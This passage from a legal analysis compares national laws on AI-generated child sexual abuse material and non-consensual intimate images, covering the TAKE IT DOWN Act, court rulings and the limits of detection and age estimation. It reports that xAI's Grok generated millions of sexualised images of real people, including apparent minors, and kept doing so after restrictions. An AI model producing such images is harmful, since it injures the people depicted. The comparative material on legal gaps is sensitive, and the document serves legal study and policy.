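The German legislature added the word "realistic" in 1997, largely because prosecutors could not always prove that an image showed real abuse. The US government made the same argument about proof in *Free Speech Coalition* and lost. In Germany, a prosecutor who cannot prove that the child in a photorealistic image is real can still win a conviction for possession.

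A private user who generates a photorealistic image of an invented ten-year-old and keeps it commits the possession offence, but not the production offence in the last row. This is almost the reverse of *Anderegg*, where the court dismissed the possession charge but not the production charge.

The law treats text differently depending on whether anyone shares it. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice held that a purely verbal description does not reproduce an actual or realistic event. A person may therefore keep an explicit story about an invented child, but commits an offence by publishing it. The same is generally true of a cartoon. Distributing fictional and unrealistic content carries a sentence of three months to five years, compared with six months to ten years for actual or realistic content.

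Section 184c separately covers young people aged fourteen to seventeen. It bans distributing pornographic content about them, whether real or fictional, but bans possession only if the content reproduces an actual event. A photorealistic pornographic image of an invented sixteen-year-old is therefore lawful to possess in Germany, while one of an invented ten-year-old is not. Misjudging apparent age by a few years could lead to the wrong conclusion about whether possessing an image is lawful.

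### Sweden's ruling on manga

Sweden's law prohibits depicting a child in a pornographic picture. It does not mention realism, and its wording covers drawings. It defines a child as someone who is under eighteen or whose puberty is not complete. The word "picture" excludes written fiction. The ban also covers private possession.

In 2012, the Swedish Supreme Court applied this law to a translator and expert on Japanese comics who had manga drawings on his computer. The lower courts had convicted him, and 39 drawings were still at issue. The Supreme Court acquitted him. The justices agreed that the pictures were pornographic and showed children, but nearly all of the figures were imaginary and nobody could mistake them for real children. The court concluded that punishing possession of these pictures would restrict freedom of expression and information more than the law's purpose required.

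One drawing was realistic enough to fall within the ban, but the court held that his possession of it was defensible in the circumstances because of his professional interest in manga. Someone without that interest might have been guilty of possessing the same drawing.

In effect, the court's ruling added a test of realism that the legislature had left out, which brought Swedish law closer to the EU directive. It did not legalise all drawings, and it does not protect photorealistic AI-generated images.

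The Swedish code also exempts people who draw or paint such a picture by hand, or make it by a similar craft, if they do not intend to share it. Typing a description into an image generator doesn't seem much like such a craft, so the exemption probably doesn't cover someone who uses AI.

### Any representation of a person

Australia's federal Criminal Code does not require the depiction to be realistic. Section 473.1 defines "child abuse material" to include material that depicts a person, "or a representation of a person", who is or appears to be under eighteen and is or appears to be engaged in a sexual pose or sexual activity. The depiction must also be one that reasonable people would regard as offensive in all the circumstances.

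Other parts of the definition cover material that *describes* such a person, including someone "implied to be" under eighteen, so they cover written fiction even if it never states the character's age. Since 2019 the definition has also included certain childlike sex dolls.

The main limit is that the material must be offensive. Under section 473.4, Australian courts must consider the standards that reasonable adults generally accept, any literary, artistic or educational merit, and the general character of the material, such as whether it is medical, legal or scientific. Merit is only one factor, so a court can find a work offensive even if it has some merit, whereas a US prosecutor relying on obscenity must show that the work lacks serious value.

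*McEwen v. Simmons* (2008), from the Supreme Court of New South Wales, is the leading case on cartoons. Alan McEwen had sexual drawings of child characters modelled on those in *The Simpsons*. A magistrate convicted him of possessing child pornography under state law and of using his computer to access it under federal law. He appealed, arguing that a cartoon character is not a "person".

Justice Adams dismissed the appeal. He accepted that the characters' hands and faces differ markedly from those of any real human being, but held that "person" includes fictional and imaginary characters, and that a departure from realism in some respects does not stop a figure from being a person. He acknowledged that the legislation's main purpose was to combat the direct exploitation of real children, but thought it was also meant to deter other material, including cartoons, that could fuel demand for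 images of real abuse.

The US Supreme Court had called that argument about demand "somewhat implausible" six years earlier. Adams did not have to test it in the same way, because he was interpreting a statute, not deciding whether it was constitutional. His judgment evidently covers four-fingered cartoon characters, but it leaves open how far a drawing can depart from the human form before it no longer represents a person.

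The federal code bans possessing child abuse material obtained or accessed through a carriage service, which includes the internet, even if the person keeps it at home. The maximum penalty is fifteen years in prison. Someone who makes an image offline may fall outside this offence, but state and territory laws have their own possession offences.

### Canada's exceptions for private expression

Section 163.1 of Canada's Criminal Code covers any visual representation, "whether or not it was made by electronic or mechanical means", of a person who "is or is depicted as being" under eighteen and engaged in explicit sexual activity. The section also covers depictions, for a sexual purpose, of the sexual organs or anal region of a person under eighteen. Since October 2025 the code has called this "child sexual abuse and exploitation material" instead of "child pornography".

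The Supreme Court of Canada interpreted the section in *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), a case about a man who possessed photographs and stories he had written. Chief Justice McLachlin's majority opinion held that "person" includes imaginary human beings, so the ban applies to drawings. A character's age depends on what a reasonable observer would think the picture shows, regardless of what the artist intended.

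Robin Sharpe argued that the ban on possession violated his freedom of expression. McLachlin agreed that it restricted this freedom but held that most of the restriction was justified. She accepted that the material could make abuse seem normal to offenders, fuel their fantasies and help them groom children. Parliament needed only a reasoned apprehension of these harms, not scientific proof. In *Free Speech Coalition*, decided the following year, the US Supreme Court considered very similar claims and found the link to abuse too indirect. The countries therefore differ more in how much proof their courts demand than in the evidence itself.

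The court nevertheless read two exceptions into the law. One protects written or visual material that a person creates alone and keeps to themselves, only for personal use. The other protects private recordings of lawful sexual activity that a person made or appears in, if they are kept only for personal use. Both exceptions also apply to the offence of making the material. McLachlin was concerned that banning diaries, private drawings and teenagers' recordings of themselves came close to controlling thought, when such material posed little risk to children.

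*Sharpe* was decided long before anyone had to consider whether the first exception covers AI-generated images. Someone who types a request and receives a finished image has arguably not created it "alone", since the model generated most of it. They could respond that a generator is a tool, like a camera. That argument would be easier to make for someone who runs a model on their own computer than for a customer of an online service, because the service may also hold a copy of the image.

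### Written fiction after *Sharpe*

When the Supreme Court decided *Sharpe*, written material was illegal only if it advocated or counselled criminal sexual activity with someone under eighteen. The case went back to trial, and in 2002 the judge acquitted Sharpe on the charges about his stories but convicted him of possessing the photographs. The stories described such crimes but did not encourage readers to commit them, and they had some artistic merit.

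Canada's Parliament responded in 2005 by extending the Criminal Code to any written material whose dominant characteristic is the description, for a sexual purpose, of illegal sexual activity with a person under eighteen. It also replaced the defence of artistic merit with one that has two conditions. The defendant must have had a legitimate purpose related to the administration of justice, science, medicine, education or art, and the conduct must not pose an undue risk of harm to children.

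Prosecutors used the wider definition to charge Yvan Godbout, a Quebec novelist who had described a father's sexual abuse of his young daughter in a horror novel based on *Hansel and Gretel*. In 2020 a Quebec Superior Court judge acquitted him and held that the 2005 rules on written material were unconstitutional. The judge thought the rules could criminalize authors who wrote about abuse without endorsing it.

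That ruling does not bind courts in other provinces, so an AI company that offers fiction writing in Canada cannot safely assume that text about an invented child is always lawful or always illegal. The phrases "dominant characteristic" and "for a sexual purpose" require someone to assess the work as a whole, as the *Miller* test does.

### Real children only

Japan's law on child prostitution and child pornography defines a child as a person under eighteen. It covers photographs, electronic records and other objects that visibly depict a child in sexual activity or in certain sexualised states of undress. It does not cover written fiction. A 2014 amendment made possession a crime, but only when the purpose is to satisfy one's own sexual curiosity. The maximum penalty is one year in prison or a fine of one million yen.

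While drafting the 2014 amendment, Japanese legislators considered having the government study manga, animation and computer graphics, but dropped the idea after publishers and artists objected. Japan exempts depictions of invented children, but a drawing can still be illegal if it shows a real child. It is therefore imprecise to say, as writers often do, that Japan exempts drawings.

In January 2020, the Supreme Court of Japan confirmed that child pornography must depict a child who exists or once existed, but held that a computer-made image can do so. The defendant had used computer graphics to make realistic nude images of girls from photographs published decades earlier. The girls had since grown up, but the court upheld his conviction, ruling that they did not still have to be under eighteen when he made the images.

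The ruling is less helpful when someone puts a real child's face on an adult's body or an AI-generated one, because the national law mainly concerns the depiction of the body and its pose. Tottori, a prefecture in western Japan, addressed part of this uncertainty in 2025 by extending its youth-protection ordinance to AI-generated sexual images made from photographs of real children.

Japanese law still restricts some images of invented children. Article 175 of the Penal Code bans distributing obscene documents, drawings and electronic records, whoever they depict. Japanese courts have applied it to novels and manga, and in 2025 the Tokyo police arrested four people for selling posters of AI-generated nude women who did not exist. The article does not punish people for keeping an obscene picture they don't intend to sell.

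### The countries compared

The table shows whether privately possessing each kind of depiction is an offence. It assumes that the subject appears to be about ten years old and engaged in sexual activity, and that no special defence applies. "Distribution only" means that sharing the material can be an offence but possessing it is not.

| Jurisdiction | Real depiction | Morphed image | Photorealistic invented child | Drawn or animated child | Written fiction |
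|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Yes | Yes, if it looks like a photograph or derives from one | Yes | Yes, if pornographic and obscene | Distribution only, if obscene |
| EU minimum standard | Yes | Yes, if realistic | Yes, but states may exempt private production and use | Not required unless realistic | Not required |
| Germany | Yes | Yes, if realistic | Yes | Distribution only, unless realistic | Distribution only |
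| Sweden | Yes | Yes, if realistic | Yes | No, unless realistic | No |
| Australia | Yes | Yes, if offensive | Yes, if offensive | Yes, if offensive | Yes, if offensive |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the private-creation exception applies | Yes, with the same exception | Disputed since the Quebec ruling |
| Japan | Yes, if kept for sexual curiosity | Yes if it depicts the real child's body; unclear for a face alone | Distribution only, if obscene | Distribution only, if obscene | Distribution only, if obscene |

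All of these jurisdictions ban real depictions, and most also ban photorealistic images of invented children. They disagree most about drawings and text. The age limit is eighteen in every row except Germany's, where the results differ if the subject is fourteen or older.

Suppose an online generator produces a sexual picture of an invented sixteen-year-old in the style of a Japanese comic, and the user saves it on a home computer without showing it to anyone. Possessing the picture is lawful in Japan because the child does not exist, and in Germany because the picture does not reproduce an actual event. In England, the user could receive up to three years in prison if the picture meets the three conditions in section 62. In Australia, the maximum is fifteen years if a court finds the picture offensive.

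## Intimate images of real adults

If the subject of that comic-style picture were clearly an adult, CSAM laws would not apply. Laws on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) would not apply either, because an invented adult cannot give or withhold consent. Obscenity law might still restrict selling the picture, as it might with any explicit picture. If the picture were instead a photorealistic fake of the user's colleague, publishing it could be a federal crime in the United States, and in England and Wales even making it without the colleague's consent would be an offence.

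### Identity and consent

Laws on NCII generally require an identifiable person who did not consent. The law on children does not require a lack of consent. Mai and colleagues note that CSAM is never consensual, so nobody has to investigate whether the child agreed.

Consent is harder to determine than identity because the picture doesn't show it. An actress and a stranger could ask the same generator for the same nude image of her and receive matching files, but in England only the stranger would commit an offence. Someone can also consent to a partner making an intimate image without consenting to its publication, a distinction that is explicit in US federal law.

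### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) is the main U.S. federal law on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* counts seven offences in the law. Four concern publishing an intimate image, one for each combination of adult or minor and authentic image or "digital forgery". The other three concern threats to publish.

An image is a digital forgery if it meets all of these conditions:

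- it is an "intimate visual depiction", a term from a 2022 law that covers sexually explicit conduct and certain kinds of nudity, but not a person in a bikini;
- it shows an identifiable individual, defined in much the same words as in the federal provision on morphed images of children;
- someone created or altered it with software, AI or other technology;
- a reasonable person viewing it as a whole could not distinguish it from an authentic image of that individual.

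Prosecutors must also prove that the defendant knowingly published the forgery online without the person's consent, and either meant to cause harm or did cause it. Psychological, financial and reputational harm all count. The maximum sentence is two years.

What the image depicts must also not be a matter of public concern, and the person must not have voluntarily exposed it in a public or commercial setting. This second limit makes sense for authentic images but is awkward for forgeries. If an adult performer has sold explicit films, a forger might argue that she has already exposed her body commercially. She could reply that the forgery depicts a scene she never took part in. Her reading seems better, but the text is ambiguous.

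For the offences involving minors, prosecutors have to prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse someone sexually. Consent is not part of these offences. They exclude images that count as CSAM or as obscene depictions of minors under section 1466A, so they are most useful for nude images of identifiable children that meet neither definition.

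The Take It Down Act punishes only publishing NCII and threatening to publish it, although *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes it as criminalising the creation of NCII. Someone who generates a fake nude of an adult neighbour and shows it to no one commits no offence under the Act. If the neighbour were a child and the image sexually explicit, possessing it would be a federal crime under the provision on morphed images.

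James Strahler of Ohio, who pleaded guilty in April 2026, was the first person convicted under the Act. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that he had used dozens of AI platforms and made more than 700 illicit images. He received fifteen years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole* lists one charge under the Act, for publishing digital forgeries, alongside two of cyberstalking and one concerning child abuse images. The Act can therefore account for at most two of the fifteen years, and the rest must come from the older offences.

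### Removal within 48 hours

Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required platforms to remove NCII when the person shown asks them to. The request must be signed, identify the image and state a good-faith belief that it is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

Victims had good reason to want a deadline for removal. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites an earlier test of the social media platform X in which reports of non-consensual sexual content led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints worked quickly.

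The duty applies to public services that mainly provide a forum for users' content, and to services that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images (NCII) as part of their business. It clearly covers X. It probably doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot that returns pictures privately to one user, because such a chatbot hardly serves as a forum for users' content.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) mentions civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. The ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* reports that the agency sent reminders to large companies, including Amazon, Meta, TikTok and X, before the compliance deadline. The FTC then warned twelve companies offering "nudify" tools that they appeared to be breaking the law because victims had no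 way to request removal. In September 2026 the agency was still telling the public where to complain about platforms that miss the removal deadline, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). These steps are warnings and requests for evidence, so they give little indication of how the agency will treat a platform that contests a request.

Victims of digital forgeries may not be able to sue under federal law. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* explains that the Act contains no express right to do so. A 2022 federal law lets victims sue over authentic images, but it is unsettled whether that law also covers forgeries. Congress created separate crimes for authentic images and forgeries and did not amend the 2022 law, which suggests that the law doesn't cover forgeries. But the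 new Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of "intimate visual depiction", the term the 2022 law uses, so that law may cover them.

Fontana and colleagues cite early evidence on deterrence from a 2026 study of three forums where people make synthetic NCII. In that study, Cuevas and Ribeiro found that a new US regulation had not suppressed the activity on those forums.

### England and Wales

The offences in England and Wales are simpler to prove. Under the Sexual Offences Act 2003, as amended, it is an offence to share an intimate image of someone who does not consent, unless the sharer reasonably believes that they do. Prosecutors don't have to prove harm or an intention to cause it, though some motives raise the maximum sentence.

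The wording covers a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state. A computer-made image counts if it appears to be a photograph. The police can therefore charge a person who shared an explicit picture of a victim online without first establishing whether the picture is real. US prosecutors would have to choose between two offences with different elements.

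Parliament made it an offence to create such images in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Creating an intimate image without consent, or requesting one, became unlawful on 6 February 2026, according to Ofcom (2026), the online safety regulator. Possessing such an image of an adult is still not an offence, so someone who keeps a fake sent by a friend has not broken this law. If the subject looked like a child, the same person could go to prison for possessing a pseudo-photograph.

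### Fakes that deceive nobody

The word "indistinguishable" leaves a gap in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A recognisable cartoon of a real woman having sex is not a digital forgery under the Act, even if many people see it and it humiliates her, because nobody would mistake it for a photograph.

The Act is harder to apply to labelled fakes. If a photorealistic image carries the caption "AI-generated", a defendant could say that a reasonable person viewing it "as a whole" would know it was not authentic. A prosecutor could reply that the Act requires comparing one image with another, and that a caption does not change how the image looks. The prosecutor's reading fits the Act's purpose better, since otherwise anyone could avoid liability by adding a few words. It is less convincing if the label is a large watermark across the picture, because the watermark is part of the image.

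A seizure in June 2026 gives the prosecutor's reading some support. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* reports that the government took control of CFAKE.com, a site with hundreds of thousands of deepfakes. The site's name strongly suggested that the images were fake, but a federal judge still found probable cause to believe that the site was being used to violate the Act. Probable cause is a low standard, though, and judges normally decide on warrants without hearing from the other side.

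The duty to remove images may cover more than the crime does. It applies to any "intimate visual depiction" of an identifiable person published without consent, and that part of the Act does not repeat the word "indistinguishable". A victim could argue that a platform must take down an obvious fake even though publishing it was not a crime.

English law has a smaller gap. The image must look like a photograph, so the offences don't cover cartoons, but nobody has to believe that the scene took place.

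| Explicit image of an adult, published without consent | TAKE IT DOWN Act | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic recording | Crime, if the other elements are present | Crime |
| Photorealistic fake of a real person | Crime, if the other elements are present | Crime |
| The same fake with a caption saying so | Disputable | Crime |
| Recognisable cartoon of a real person | Not covered | Not covered |
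| Photorealistic person who does not exist | Not covered | Not covered |

### Grok

The largest known case of a deployed model producing sexualised images of real people began on 29 December 2025. X gave its users a feature for altering photographs with xAI's chatbot Grok. The Independent reports that the feature could undress real people in photographs or put them in sexual positions.

On 5 January, AI Forensics published the first of three sample-based estimates of the scale. Its *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 images and found that 53% showed people in minimal attire, 81% of whom appeared to be women. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women.

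The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, produced the best-known figure. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains. Analysts using AI classified 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is 65%, or about three million images if the sample is representative. CCDH also estimated that Grok made 23,000 sexualised images of children, but this figure is much less precise because it is based on roughly 100 images in the sample.

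The estimate of three million sexualised outputs from Grok is not a count of crimes. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented. "Sexualised" is also a wider category than "intimate". The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not cover a picture of a woman in a bikini, even if it is fake and she objects to it. English law is broader than US law and includes images of people covered only by underwear, though it is less clear whether a bikini counts.

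X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added further restrictions on 14 January. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that the company said Grok's account on X would no longer alter images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, anywhere in the world. The company also said it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or similar clothing where such images are illegal. The first rule depends on whether the person is real, and the second also depends on the user's location. Neither rule mentions consent, which is sensible because consent is the hardest element to check.

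They did not work completely. Engadget reported that the standalone Grok app could still digitally undress people, and IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the service in June. Reuters found that Grok would generate sexualised images even when users said that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

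Fontana and colleagues measured how often Grok produced sexualised images of real people on X after the restrictions. They collected two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and could analyse 50,041 in which it had generated an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user had apparently asked for a sexualised image of a real person and received one. A researcher then checked each of these and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of those analysed. Excluding 57 in which users presented themselves as the person shown lowers the rate to 2.94%.

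The 65% and 3% figures can't be compared to measure how much the restrictions reduced abuse, because CCDH counted any sexualised image, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests about real people that Grok had fulfilled. Their study does show that the abuse continued after the January changes. A group of 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56% of the confirmed cases.

The study also shows how hard both legal elements are to judge. When three of its authors independently labelled 200 conversations, they sometimes disagreed about whether an image showed a real person or whether it was intimate. They could not verify consent in any case, because a user who claims to be the person in the image may be lying, and a user who asks for an image of someone else may have that person's permission.

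### What regulators and courts have done

Grok posts its replies publicly on X, so one request can both create an image and publish it. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a user who makes a fake in the standalone app and keeps it to themselves commits no offence. A user who asks for one in a public thread may commit an offence, if a court decides that the user published the image Grok's account posted. In England, sharing such images was already an offence during the episode, but the offence of creating them came into force four weeks after the first restrictions.

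British regulators face similar limits. Ofcom began investigating X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January, but said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok. The Act generally does not cover images that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic, in which case the service must check users' ages. Britain's data protection regulator is investigating both X and xAI. Its powers depend on whether the companies misused personal data, so again a real person must be involved.

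In October, Ofcom narrowed its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) to X's duties on illegal content. The investigation was still open, and Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, and the European Commission opened its own on 26 January (Common Sense Media, 2026). According to NAAG, 35 US attorneys general wrote to xAI demanding that its safeguards reduce the production of NCII, not just put it behind a paywall.

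Jess Asato, a Labour MP, is asking the High Court in London to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok so that it stops making sexualised images of her. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, describes the case as a test of an AI company's liability for its outputs. An order about a named person would be easier to apply than a general duty to recognise real people, because xAI would know whose likeness to look for.

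### First Amendment objections

Laws against NCII restrict speech because of its content, and most of that speech falls outside the traditional unprotected categories. A nude image of an adult is usually not obscene, and *Stevens* makes it harder to create a new unprotected category. Critics can therefore argue that these laws must pass strict scrutiny.

The best reply is that the supreme courts of Vermont and Minnesota applied strict scrutiny to state laws on sharing intimate images and upheld them. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a similar law under a less demanding test. But those courts relied largely on privacy, and a forgery does not reveal anything private. Defenders of laws against forged images therefore need a different argument, such as the comparison with defamation that the Sixth Circuit made in Boland's case. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews that showed isolation and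 lasting damage to social lives among 75 victims of image-based sexual abuse, though not all of them were victims of fakes.

The defamation argument is strongest when people believe the image is real, which is a reason to keep the "indistinguishable" test despite the gap it leaves. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a crude sexual parody of a famous preacher partly because nobody could reasonably have taken it as fact. A law that banned every sexual cartoon of a politician would be hard to reconcile with that decision. The TAKE IT DOWN Act avoids most of this conflict through its realism test and its exception for matters of public concern. The satire argument also offers little defense to people who make fakes of private individuals. Mai and colleagues cite a study of the message board 4chan in which 55.8% of the targets were not celebrities.

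The Act's removal system is easier to criticize than its criminal offence. A platform that wrongly leaves an image up risks a civil penalty, but the Act protects it from claims if it removes lawful material in good faith. It has two days to decide and often cannot check consent, so the safest course is to delete whatever people complain about. The removal rules also lack the criminal offence's exception for matters of public concern. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* warns that they may cover a broader range of content than the offence does. Supporters can point out that a longer deadline would give an image more time to spread, and that each request needs a signature and a statement of good faith. These requirements may discourage some false requests, but the removal provisions set no specific penalty for making one and give the person who posted the image no right to respond before the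 platform removes it.

xAI has brought a First Amendment case of its own, against Minnesota's law on nudification services. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for the company or for such apps, but thinks that the law is so overbroad that xAI is right to challenge it.

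## Which legal tests can be applied by looking at an output

Minnesota's law applies only if the person in the picture is identifiable. A court can hear from the victim and people who know them, but the company that runs the generator has to decide this without that evidence.

A picture is good evidence for legal tests that concern what it looks like, but other tests concern facts that nobody could discover by looking at it.

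### Does the subject exist?

Whether an image shows a real person is a separate question from whether it came from a camera or a model. A morphed image, for example, comes from a model and still shows a real person. A company already knows that its own outputs are AI-generated, so detection software matters more for pictures that users upload, and for police and platforms that find a file later.

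Face portraits are a fairly easy case. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 AI models with 1,667 adults who had judged portraits from the same collection one at a time. The adults were right 85% of the time, ranging from about 88% for people in their twenties to 66% for people in their sixties. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%. However, the fake portraits came from generators available in July 2025, and over six runs with different example pictures, the models changed their answer at least once on about a quarter of the images.

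People do worse on harder material. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) tested 165 people on pictures chosen to be difficult, and they averaged 54%, barely better than guessing. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) used the kind of photograph people submit in civil disputes, such as pictures of damaged goods and receipts. Its 136 participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but did no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators. Four AI models never mistook an authentic photograph for a fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the images from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. These pictures mostly showed objects, so the figures may not carry over to pictures of people.

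Specialised detectors are also less accurate on images from newer generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares twelve detectors. The highest accuracy was 99.8% on images from Stable Diffusion 1.3, an early open model, but 76.4% on images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most realistic test. It uses 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs. Ten visual detectors averaged 58% balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to fakes and genuine photographs, so guessing scores 50%. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached 79%. General-purpose models can use information about events as well as visual flaws. One labelled a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire as fake partly because the sign had survived the fire.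 Such information doesn't help when an image shows an unknown person in a private room.

Even a perfect detector of AI-generated images would not settle the legal question, because a picture made by a model may or may not show a real person. Other evidence usually settles it. For example, police may match the face to a known victim, or the user may admit whom they had in mind. Some developers put a watermark in their images that identifies the model, and Mai and colleagues note that this can help police separate people who created an image from people who downloaded it. But the watermark does not identify the person in the picture.

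### Is the subject identifiable?

Face-recognition software typically converts each face into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are. It reports a match if the similarity passes a threshold. A developer has to choose that threshold without legal guidance.

A high similarity score can also be misleading. Mai and colleagues describe research on six face-recognition systems that use synthetic faces. In every dataset, the researchers could match synthetic faces to real training faces with a similarity threshold. But when people reviewed the matches, some pictures had no visible face, and the reviewers disagreed about whether the faces in others were similar. The researchers concluded that passing a threshold was not enough to prove that a real person's face had leaked into the output.

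Another cited study found that people's judgements of identity differ from computed similarity, although it used faces altered with older techniques. This matters because statutes don't say whether an automated tool must reach the same answer as a human investigator. A tool could let through a likeness that a victim's classmates would recognise at once, or block a face that nobody would connect with a real person.

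The number of comparisons makes this harder. Suppose a threshold wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. Comparing two faces would almost never produce a false match, but checking one invented face against photographs of 100 million people would produce about 100. A search that finds no match doesn't prove that the person is invented either, since a real person may be missing from the database.

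People can be recognised by features other than their faces. US federal law mentions unique birthmarks, and forensic researchers have studied tattoos, skin marks, and the patterns of knuckles and veins. Mai and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone has studied these features in synthetic images, or whether they remain reliable in such images. A generator might add marks the real person doesn't have or omit marks they do have.

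Identifiability is much easier to check when a company knows whom to look for. It can compare outputs with reference photographs of well-known people, or of someone like Jess Asato who has asked for protection. It can't do this for most private individuals, and in the 4chan study more than half of the targets were not celebrities.

### What an uploaded photograph adds

An uploaded photograph can give the company something to compare the output with. One user might type a description of a red-haired woman in an office, while another uploads a photograph of a red-haired colleague and asks for changes to it. The two outputs may look equally real, but in the second case the company has a photograph that probably shows an actual person, and it can check whether her face is still in the output. It doesn't need to know her name, and US prosecutors wouldn't have to prove it either.

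Mai and colleagues distinguish between techniques that start from an existing image of a real person and complete synthetic generation, which may not involve a real individual. When a system edits part of a photograph or transfers a face, the output may keep the real person's likeness because it is built from their image. With complete generation, there may be no particular person to compare the output with.

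The company is also better placed than anyone who sees the edited image later, because it has both versions from the start. Yu and colleagues point out that a small edit may come to light only days after publication, when a reporter finds the original. Most of the detectors they tested missed local alterations, even when they correctly accepted the unedited photograph.

An upload does not prove that the person shown is real, because it could be a painting or an AI-generated portrait. A detector could look for such cases, but its mistakes might be dangerous. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught every AI-generated portrait in the main test by Kim and colleagues, but it also labelled 22.7% of the genuine photographs as AI-generated. A company that relied on those labels to decide whose pictures it could alter would treat the people in more than a fifth of genuine photographs as invented. It is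 safer to assume that any upload that looks like a photograph of a person shows a real person.

Text can also provide evidence that a person is real, since a request may name them or describe them as the user's neighbour. But if a user closely describes a private individual without saying that the person is real, the request looks the same as one for an invented character.

### How old is the subject?

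Three different ages can matter in law:

- **Recorded age** is the age on a birth certificate or similar document. It decides whether an ordinary photograph shows a child under English law.
- **Stated age** is the age that a request, caption or story gives the subject.
- **Apparent age** is how old the subject looks to a viewer. It decides whether a pseudo-photograph shows a child.

An invented subject has no recorded age. It may have a stated age, an apparent age or both, and the two can conflict.

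A company can read a stated age directly. In written fiction, that is usually the only evidence of age, although a story may imply an age by mentioning a school year. A stated age is less reliable for images because the generator may not follow it. *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?* (2025) compares the age requested in a prompt with the age that software estimated from the resulting portrait. With one combination of generator and estimator, men looked 2.18 years older than requested on average, and women 0.66 years older. With another generator, Asian subjects looked 2.62 years younger than requested. Part of the difference may come from the estimator, since its biases seemed more pronounced on synthetic faces than on real ones.

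Apparent age is visible in the picture, and software can estimate it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public test of such software, using millions of photographs of real people whose ages are on record. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reported that the lowest mean absolute error (the average size of the error, whether too high or too low) on one set of visa photographs had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1. In February 2026, the best algorithm for men from West Africa had an error of 2.5 years, according to *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*, from the trade publication Biometric Update.

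An age estimate that is off by three years matters little for most subjects, but it can decide the case when the subject is close to eighteen. The table shows how often software would put a person on the wrong side of eighteen if its estimates followed a bell curve centred on the true age, with a mean absolute error of three years.

| True age | Chance of an estimate on the wrong side of 18 |
|---|---|
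| 10 | 2% |
| 14 | 14% |
| 17 | 40% |
| 19 | 40% |
| 25 | 3% |

Real estimators are probably worse than this at recognising older teenagers as minors, because their errors are not centred on the true age. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) finds that its model overestimates the ages of younger subjects and underestimates those of older ones, switching from one to the other somewhere between thirty and forty.

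Averages also hide large differences between groups. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) describes NIST results in which one algorithm judged 6% of 17-year-old men born in Eastern Europe to be at least 25, compared with 84% of those born in West Africa. Newer software does better overall. According to *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, also from Biometric Update, the lowest false-pass rate for underage people in the equivalent test was 1.7% in May 2026.

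That 1.7% depends on a wide safety margin. Websites that use these checks often require an estimated age of at least 25 and ask anyone who looks younger for other proof, such as an identity document. An invented person has no such proof, so a company can't check further if the picture is borderline.

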